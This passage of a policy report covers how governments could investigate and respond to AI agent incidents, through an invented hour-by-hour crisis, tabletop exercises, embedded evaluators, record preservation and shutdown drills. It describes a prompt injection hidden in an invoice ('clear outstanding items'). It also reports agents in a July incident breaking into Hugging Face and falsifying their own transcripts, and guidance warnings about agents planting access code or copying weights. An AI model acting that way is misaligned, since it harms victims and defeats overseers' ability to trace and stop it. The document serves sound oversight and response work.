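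Some of these weaknesses would be worse with AI. After a crash, the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union have different interests, so they have reason to challenge the manufacturer. With a closed model, one company has most of the knowledge. An agency could bring in the victim and the makers of the other software involved. In July, those would have been Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The NTSB takes custody of the wreckage and the flight recorders, while OpenAI kept all the original records. An AI investigator would need its own copy of such records before anyone could edit or lose the originals.

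### A checklist for reading an account

1. **Scope.** Which dates, models and systems does the account cover? Who set those limits, and what had already happened before the first date?
2. **Who chose the data.** Did the investigators select the records, or did the company? Did anyone test the selection against a second set of records, and what share of the activity did it turn out to contain?
3. **Redactions.** Does the account mark where someone removed information and explain why? Did the removals affect the cause or only trade secrets, and has any regulator seen the full version?
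4. **Dated corrections.** Has the author marked each change with a date? Compare the earliest version with the latest, and the summary with the full report. If a claim has disappeared, ask what evidence replaced it.
5. **What an outsider reproduced.** Which findings has someone else confirmed from their own evidence? In July, Hugging Face could confirm the stolen credentials from its own records. OpenAI says JFrog worked with it to reproduce the flaws in Artifactory. JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced the internal model's behaviour.

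## A crisis worked through hour by hour

A duty officer, the person on call at a government agency when the first report of an incident arrives, may have to decide overnight whether to trust the only account there is, without the weeks that would allow an official to compare several. The case below, in which every company, event and number is invented, shows how that could go.

A developer has released a model that other companies build into their software as an agent. Hospitals use it to manage medicine orders, and banks use it to screen payments. They buy it through two cloud companies, Cloud A and Cloud B, which run it on their own servers. The duty officer works at a national cyber security agency. The agency cannot order a developer to withdraw a model, but the health ministry and the banking regulator can tell hospitals and banks to stop using one.

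In the United States, the officer might work at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House's new AI task force does not include the agency.

### Hour 0: two phone calls

At 9 p.m. on a Friday, a hospital calls to say that its agent cancelled 40 medicine orders that afternoon and labelled them duplicates. Soon afterwards, the banking regulator passes on a report from a bank whose agent released payments that staff had put on hold. The reports seem unrelated until the officer asks which model each organisation uses. The hospital knows only the name of its software supplier, and it takes until 10:30 to establish that both agents run on the same model.

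Everything the officer knows has come from the victims, who can say what the agents did but not why. Someone may have stolen the accounts, or hidden instructions in a document that the agents read, a technique called prompt injection. The model may also be misbehaving without any outside interference.

The officer asks both victims to take away the agent's power to change orders or payments, to check everything it did that week, and to save its logs before anyone resets it. These steps make sense whatever the cause. The officer then calls the developer and both cloud companies with three demands:

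- **Preserve the records.** This covers every hospital and bank account, and the companies should suspend any automatic deletion.
- **List the running copies.** For each copy, the list should give its location, its version, the filters around it and the person who can stop it.
- **Name two contacts.** Each company should provide an engineer who can answer questions and an executive who can order a stop, both reachable all weekend.

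Waiting at this hour to find out whether this is misuse or misbehaviour would be a mistake. Fear of lawsuits may also delay the hospital. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) reports that on November 12 President Trump's AI advisers discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. The main American law protecting companies that share threat information dates from 2015 and was due to expire in December.

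### Hour 6: a plausible explanation

By 3 a.m. on Saturday, the cloud companies have found harmful actions in 11 of about 900 accounts. The developer's engineer suspects misuse. Eight of the 11 agents had read an invoice from the same medical supplier, which contained hidden text telling any AI system to "clear outstanding items". The hospitals' agents had cleared medicine orders, and the banks' agents had cleared holds on payments. The other three accounts show no trace of the invoice.

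Voluntary American guidance on incidents in training and testing, published on October 16, distinguishes misuse from misbehaviour. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. They count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, even though the instructions come from an attacker. By that definition, eight accounts look like misuse and three may be misbehaviour.

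The officer can ask engineers to repeat an affected agent's work on an isolated copy of the model, with the invoice removed. If the agent still cancels orders, the hidden text can't be the whole explanation. The officer should also ask how many times they ran the test, because ten clean runs prove little. A fault that appears once in 200 runs has only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in ten.

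The developer's list of copies has also arrived. It includes 14 places where the model is running, but the cloud companies' lists add up to 16. Cloud B had kept an older version running for customers who had not upgraded, and the developer's staff had forgotten about it.

The companies could block the invoice and suspend the 11 accounts, or they could take away every agent's power to act. The officer accepts the narrower measure for now and sends every hospital and bank using the model a description of the invoice and the actions to look for. It would be a mistake to stop investigating at this hour just because the invoice explains most of what has happened.

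### Hour 24: the developer says "contained"

At 9 p.m. on Saturday, the developer's executive tells the officer that the incident is contained. The company has blocked the hidden text on all 16 copies, and nobody has reported a harmful action for nine hours. The company still can't explain the three odd accounts, and its formal report to a regulator may not be due for days.

Ministers want to know whether to tell every hospital and bank to stop using the model. The officer's team estimates a full stop would cost $10 million an hour in delayed treatment and payments. If the incident is uncontained, meaning harmful actions will continue despite the developer's measures, leaving the model on would cost $100 million an hour.

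Let *p* be the chance that the incident is uncontained. Leaving the model on costs $100 million × *p* an hour on average, and stopping it costs $10 million. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 10 percent. Before the executive called, the team had put *p* at 20 percent, which favours stopping. The officer has to decide how far the executive's assurance should lower that figure.

That depends on how often the developer would say "contained" in each situation. Suppose it says so 95 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is not. It may be wrong honestly, because its staff have missed a copy or an account. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

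*p* after the assurance = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 13.6 percent

The same sum is easier to follow as a count of 1,000 similar incidents.

| | Uncontained | Contained | Total | Share uncontained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Developer says "contained" | 120 | 760 | 880 | 13.6% |
| Independent check finds it contained | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

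With a 13.6 percent chance that the incident is uncontained, leaving the model on would cost an average of $13.6 million an hour, so the officer should advise a stop. The last row shows the outcome if outside specialists had done the check instead. They also clear 95 percent of contained incidents, but wrongly clear only 20 percent of uncontained ones. A clean result from them would lower the chance to 5 percent, and the model could stay on.

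If the developer had admitted that the incident was not contained, the chance would have risen to 67 percent. The officer would therefore advise a stop whatever the developer said, so the developer's assurance has no value for this decision, although its engineers' information is useful in other ways. The independent check would come back clean in 80 percent of cases, and the model could then stay on. Averaged over clean and failed checks, the expected cost would be $6 million an hour instead of $10 million, so having the check ready on Saturday night would be worth about $4 million an hour.

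### Changing the numbers

The officer's starting estimate matters most. The table applies the same error rates to different starting points.

| Starting chance that the incident is uncontained | After the developer's assurance | After a clean independent check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6%: leave on | 2.3%: leave on |
| 20% | 13.6%: stop | 5.0%: leave on |
| 30% | 21.3%: stop | 8.3%: leave on |
| 40% | 29.6%: stop | 12.3%: stop |

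The developer's assurance changes the decision only if the officer's initial estimate is between 10 and 15 percent, while a clean check changes it for any initial estimate between 10 and about 35 percent.

A more reliable developer would also change the answer. Starting from 20 percent, the officer could leave the model on if the developer gave false assurances in fewer than about 42 percent of uncontained incidents. This threshold is useful in discussions with colleagues because they can debate whether the developer's rate is above or below it without agreeing on an exact figure.

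The costs matter just as much. If a shutdown cost $15 million an hour, the threshold would rise to 15 percent and the developer's word would be enough to justify leaving the model on. If an uncontained incident cost $300 million an hour, the threshold would fall to about 3 percent and even the clean check would not be enough.

A middle option would let the agents answer questions but not change orders or payments. Suppose this cost $3 million an hour and prevented 80 percent of the harm. At 13.6 percent, its average total cost would be about $5.7 million an hour, less than either a full stop or leaving the model alone. But somebody would also have to check the 80 percent figure, and each software supplier would have to make the change in its own product. The officer advises a full stop on Saturday night and asks the suppliers to prepare the restricted version.

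### Where the calculation fails

A price per hour doesn't distinguish a lost payment, which a bank can often recover, from a death, which is permanent. An agent may also start something that continues after the model stops. National Law Review reports that the American guidance warns about agents planting code to reopen access later, copying model weights and running models without monitoring. If an extra hour could let that happen, the officer should include the full cleanup cost in that hour's harm. At $1 billion an hour, the threshold would be 1 percent. A stop can also cause irreversible harm if a hospital has no other way to process its medicine orders, so the officer needs to know which hospitals have a fallback before advising one.

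The calculation also treats every hour alike. In practice, the officer can leave the model on and stop it as soon as new harm appears. That works for harm that shows up quickly, such as a released payment, but a cancelled medicine order may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

All the probabilities are guesses. No published figures show how often a developer's early assurance turns out to be wrong. Infobae, citing Reuters, says that AI companies disclosed many of this year's agent incidents weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. That is a reason for caution, but late disclosure is different from a false assurance. OpenAI's July shutdown is a closer match. Staff reported that every workload was down, and six days later the company found another checkpoint. One example isn't enough to estimate a rate, so the officer should trust the calculation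 only if the answer stays the same across every plausible set of numbers.

The specialists' check may share the developer's error. If the specialists work from the developer's list of copies, they will also miss any copy that isn't on it. If the check were independent, a clean result would lower the chance that the developer is wrong to about 3 percent. But if the check wrongly clears 70 percent of the incidents that the developer also got wrong, the chance is 10.4 percent, and the model should be stopped. The specialists therefore need their own source of records, such as the cloud companies' lists.

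### Hour 72: deciding whether to restart

By 9 p.m. on Monday, the model has been off for 48 hours, at an estimated cost of $480 million. Specialists from the national testing institute have searched the cloud companies' records for every account held by a hospital or bank. They found the same hidden text in a different supplier's file, which explains two of the three odd accounts but not the third. They have also run the affected tasks thousands of times without the text and could not make the model misbehave.

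The officer now has evidence that did not come from the developer. It points to misuse, so the officer passes both files to the police. The model also followed instructions in an invoice too readily, a flaw only the developer can fix.

Ministers could restart everything, keep the model off until someone explains the last account, or restart in stages. The officer recommends stages, beginning with the restricted version. Banks get the full version back before hospitals do because banking mistakes are easier to reverse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists confirming containment before agents resume work as one of the steps in the American guidance.

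The incident continues after the restart. Investigators have yet to examine the last account, so the companies should keep preserving records. The officer should write down what evidence would make ministers stop the model again.

### What the published exercises found

Governments and researchers have rehearsed AI crises since 2024. The closest match to this case is three exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe ran them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers facing cyberattacks by criminals who used FlowGPT, a fictional model that the ministers' own government had backed.

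The players had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks, so they depended on the developer's voluntary assessments, as the officer does at hour 24. They also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds for that in advance. They found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence, which supports the officer's notice at hour 6. Later in the game, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. An official can't work out a stop decision for such a model, because nobody can withdraw the copies already released.

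These players knew from the start that criminals were misusing the model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the players didn't know the cause at first. RAND ran the two-hour game four times, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

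Until then, the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, some would have prepared for military confrontation, but if it was a rogue AI, they would have needed China's help to contain it. They therefore looked for "no-regret" steps that would be right either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The officer's demands at hour 0 follow the same logic. The players also wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems but did not know which those were.

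They had no estimates of what their emergency measures would do to the economy, either. This is a problem for the stop calculation, because its threshold depends on a starting cost of $10 million an hour, and a real officer would probably not have that number on a Saturday night.

RAND's evidence shows what players felt they lacked but can't show which response would have worked. Of the 50 players in the four games, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials. Later RAND games covered other kinds of crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on AI-designed biological threats, with 119 participants, and seven games on foreign campaigns to stir up unrest over AI. In those seven games, players struggled to identify the culprit in time to respond.

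CISA ran the US government's first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA says it lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The agency did not publish the scenario, but Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants thought AI incidents needed a different playbook from an ordinary hack. A second exercise tested a draft of such a playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Both exercises covered the security of AI systems and how companies and the government share information. They are useful for the calls at hour 0, but an agent that may be acting on its own is a different problem.

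The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a US think tank's simulation that came closer to that problem. Its players had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company. Very little existing work covers what to do after an AI system escapes control, according to Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for containing such systems.

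OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have privately rehearsed scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or power supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays an Axios report. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold such exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Because the companies' results are private, a duty officer can't tell how long a developer took in rehearsal to list the running copies of its system, or whether the list was complete.

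## Arrangements to make before an incident

In the invented case, the duty officer had to ask companies on a Friday night for records, contacts and a list of running copies that they had never agreed to supply. A government can arrange most of this in advance. It could place outside evaluators in the company, require records, secure a copy of the model, keep specialists on call, test shutdowns and set up a permanent investigation board. Developers have made the most progress on admitting outside evaluators, and only since October 2026.

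### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

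With an embedded team, responders have people who already know the company's systems when an incident starts. METR's investigators had to learn OpenAI's systems during their six days there. An evaluator who had been reading OpenAI's internal alerts since the spring might have noticed that the warnings of late May, June 27 and July 5 all involved Artifactory. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

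Anthropic's arrangement with the AI evaluator METR began in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic can remove only material in narrow categories that it fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. These terms are better than those METR accepted in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the time.

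One exception to the access Anthropic gives METR covers privileged exchanges with lawyers. Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating their own failures, so after an incident evaluators could lose access to the company's analysis just when they need it. The contract should list the raw records, such as transcripts and alerts, that evaluators can see no matter who runs the investigation.

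Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Rotation also guards against capture, in which evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months come to share its views. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer, but the company can still decide whether to invite them back. Only a law could take that decision away from it. Amodei has since asked for one, and his outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both embedded evaluators and audits.

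### OpenAI's November pilot

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, the day California sued it. The terms below come mainly from passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would detect it; six people for four months | Only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI |
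| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, is under discussion | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and correct faults | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

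METR can choose what to look for within its training run, so it has real independence, but on a narrow subject. Apollo has the most detailed rules on publication. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

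Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would deter an employee who thinks managers are hiding an incident, as some OpenAI staff claimed happened with the German wiki. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages may be the best record of why staff let a run continue on a night like June 27.

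OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, contrasts the terms with METR's October proposal in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under that proposal, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the proposal.

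The pilot leaves out much of what a responder would need. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so outsiders still can't tell whether staff obey the 30-minute rule. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR might still catch something like the message boards that agents set up in May in its study of the training run, but it would probably miss an attack that began in a separate hacking test, as the July attack did.

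### Records and a sealed copy of the model

A record-keeping law would help every later investigator, including one the company never invited. Existing rules cover little of what investigators would need. SB 53 requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, and the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep those systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Neither would clearly have covered transcripts of OpenAI's internal tests.

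Keeping the transcripts would be cheap. Anthropic has searched about 481 million of them. At one megabyte each, they would fill 481 terabytes, and at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost under $10,000 a month. Even if the files were 50 times larger, a month's storage would cost less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on reviewing old runs. Privacy is the more serious objection. A duty to keep every customer's conversations for years would create a large store of personal information, so the law should start by covering only internal tests and training, and require customers' records only after an incident.

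A preservation rule should also specify when deletion must stop. An agent's unauthorised entry into someone else's system would trigger both this stop and reporting. The developer should write the records to storage that agents cannot reach, because the agents in July falsified some of their own transcripts.

Transcripts aren't enough to rerun a model, so investigators also need a sealed copy of the exact checkpoint, the software that runs it, the agents' tools and instructions, and the test environment. With these, METR could have run the experiments that became impossible when OpenAI locked down its internal model. A testing institute could also use them to check a developer's repairs. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final version of that model's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked.

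Each extra copy of the package is another that could be stolen. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that well-resourced state attackers want model weights, and METR's near misses show that small evaluators can be easy to attack. Governments should leave the package on the developer's premises and encrypt it. They could split the key among the developer, an agency and a court so that any two could open the package together. This would prevent the developer from opening it alone or blocking an inquiry by withholding its share of the key.

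No developer is publicly known to have accepted such an arrangement. OpenAI came closest when it locked away its internal model in July, but it held all the keys itself. The scheme could also fail if a company sealed the wrong checkpoint. To prevent this, the company can record a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) whenever a run loads a model, and investigators can check that it matches the fingerprint of the sealed checkpoint.

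### Specialists on call and shutdown drills

A government with access to a developer's systems also needs people who can interpret what they see. Before an emergency, it could recruit specialists from universities and evaluation organisations, as well as former developer staff, and complete their security clearances and conflict-of-interest checks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already keeps a list of approved companies that organisations can hire after a hack, though experience with ordinary hacks doesn't prepare someone to examine a training run.

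Twenty people working one day a week would equal four full-time jobs. At AISI's top salary of about $195,000, that would cost $780,000 a year before overheads. The main difficulty is finding 20 people who know current systems and don't depend on a developer for work. People who left a developer some years ago are easier to clear of conflicts of interest but know less about its latest models. Embedded evaluators would be the best prepared, but their confidentiality agreements might stop them from helping an agency. Governments should ask for an emergency exception to these agreements before the evaluators start work.

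Shutdown drills test whether a developer can stop a model when an official asks. In an unannounced drill, outsiders would time how long staff take to list every copy, stop the copies and prove from the job logs that nothing is still running. The drill should fall on a weekend, when three of OpenAI's warnings arrived. It should include the cloud companies, since the developer in the invented case had forgotten one of the copies they host. Stopping a popular service even briefly is expensive, so most drills could use a harmless model, with an occasional drill on a small part of the real service.

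A drill can give false comfort if staff rehearse the same scenario each time, or if the company marks its own performance.

### A permanent investigation board

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled on the board that investigates American air accidents. The July attack strengthens the case for one. A board with legal powers could have demanded records from every likely developer while the attacker was unknown, taken its own copy of Artifactory's storage, and followed the evidence into OpenAI's training.

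Other research concentrates on the emergency itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock, examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three threats: a powerful system escaping control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. Its scenarios follow the practice in counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing what form the threat will take. A 2025 RAND Europe study examines loss of control in more detail, covering detection, escalation to governments and containment. Both studies treat the government's ability to get information from companies as necessary for everything else, and the July attack supports this view.

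Cost is the easiest objection to answer. The air-accident board spends roughly $140 million a year, and an AI board could begin with a tenth of that, which would still exceed CAISI's annual budget. Keeping the board independent would be harder, since a president could dismiss its members, as the administration dismissed those of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025. Congress could give members fixed terms, though American courts have been weakening such protections.

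Companies also object that a board would learn their trade secrets, and governments worry that foreign spies would target it. The board could keep the full evidence confidential and publish only its conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the board as it now has to trust the company. A board that froze every system involved for months could slow useful research, including safety research. Preserving a sealed copy instead would let the developer resume other work sooner.

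No country is known to have set up such a board for AI. After the White House accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but gave no details of how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Which recent steps help after an incident?

Most of the laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 are meant to prevent incidents, but two of them give responders something to use during one.

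| Step | What it does | Response or prevention |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, January 2025 | Guides companies on voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents and flaws | Response |
| Illinois SB 315 | Concerns audits of AI developers | Mainly prevention |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits | Prevention |
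| California AB 1405, introduced in 2025 | Would make AI auditors register with the state | Prevention |
| White House accord, September 29, 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Mainly prevention |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Lets the two governments contact each other about AI incidents | Response |

CISA's playbook would help most in the first hours, when a victim needs to know whom to call and what to share. Participation is voluntary, and the playbook concerns cybersecurity, so a developer might not think of it when a model misbehaves without breaking into any computer systems.

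An audit can help responders indirectly, because the auditor will have described the company's monitoring and shutdown procedures before an incident gave anyone a reason to make them look better. An audit law should therefore let investigators obtain the auditor's working papers. SB 813's original protection from lawsuits would have made a company's records harder to get, because victims often obtain them by suing. It might also have led developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Registering auditors under AB 1405 would help agencies find them and let the public report bad ones.

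Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. They agreed to have an internal team check their safety controls, an independent outsider assess them, and a board committee oversee both. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it includes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. As press accounts describe these commitments, none would require a company to report an incident, preserve records or admit officials. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing but did not sign, although both companies resell other developers' models through their clouds.

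The US–China channel, which Amodei calls an "incident reporting hotline", would have been useful between July 16 and July 20, when nobody could say whose model had attacked Hugging Face. American officials could have asked whether a Chinese developer had lost control of a model. China might not have known, or might not have answered honestly, but even an unhelpful call could have delayed a hasty accusation.

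### Ranking the measures

The ranking below assumes the hardest case, an internal model that only its developer runs. "Yes" means outsiders could do most of the task without taking the developer's word, and "partly" means they could check some of it. The entries are judgements and assume each measure works as intended.

| Measure | Notice | Trace | Stop | Diagnose | Repair | Certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
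| 1. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 2. Investigation board with legal powers | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Compulsory records | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| 4. Sealed copy of the model and tools | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| 5. Specialists on call | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Shutdown drills | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

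Embedded evaluators rank first because only they are present before the incident. OpenAI's pilot would rank much lower. It would be rated "partly" for noticing and diagnosing, and only for the models and periods it covers. A board would arrive later but could go to any company, including one that had refused evaluators.

Specialists rank low because on their own they can do little except help a victim read its logs. But without them, the board would have nobody to examine a training run or open the sealed copy. Stopping an internal model requires the legal power to order a shutdown, which none of these measures gives outsiders. Records and drills would let officials check whether the developer had obeyed such an order.

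A government that can do only one thing this year should require developers to keep the records needed to investigate an incident. Keeping them costs little and doesn't depend on finding scarce experts, and nobody can recreate them afterward. A government can set up an investigation board or train specialists after an attack and still have them investigate it, provided the evidence has survived.
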